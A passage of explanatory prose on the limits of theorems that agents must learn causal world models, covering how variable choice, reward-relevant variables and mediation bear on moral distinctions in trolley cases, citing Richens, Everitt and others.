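The theorem assumes a set of variables that describe the environment, and the changes are interventions on those variables. Experimenters who varied different quantities would recover different models, even from the same agent, as with the two stereos described earlier. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent has a separate internal variable for a harm, or that anyone could find such a variable without first knowing what to look for.

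The result also covers only variables that affect the agent's reward. If a robot's reward does not depend on whether the worker survives, the robot could meet the theorem's conditions perfectly and have learned nothing about the worker. The agent's model may therefore omit the side effects that a moral reasoner most needs to detect.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that its reward depends on. This is true of the spectator's guess but not of turning a switch or pushing a person. A later paper, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation", where a decision affects the reward through other variables. The trolley cases require such an extension, but it would not remove the need to choose the variables first.

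*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and others, argues that an agent that can achieve many different goals requiring several steps must have learned to predict how its actions change the state of its environment. If the states are too coarse, however, these predictions do not distinguish the switch from the push, as explained earlier.
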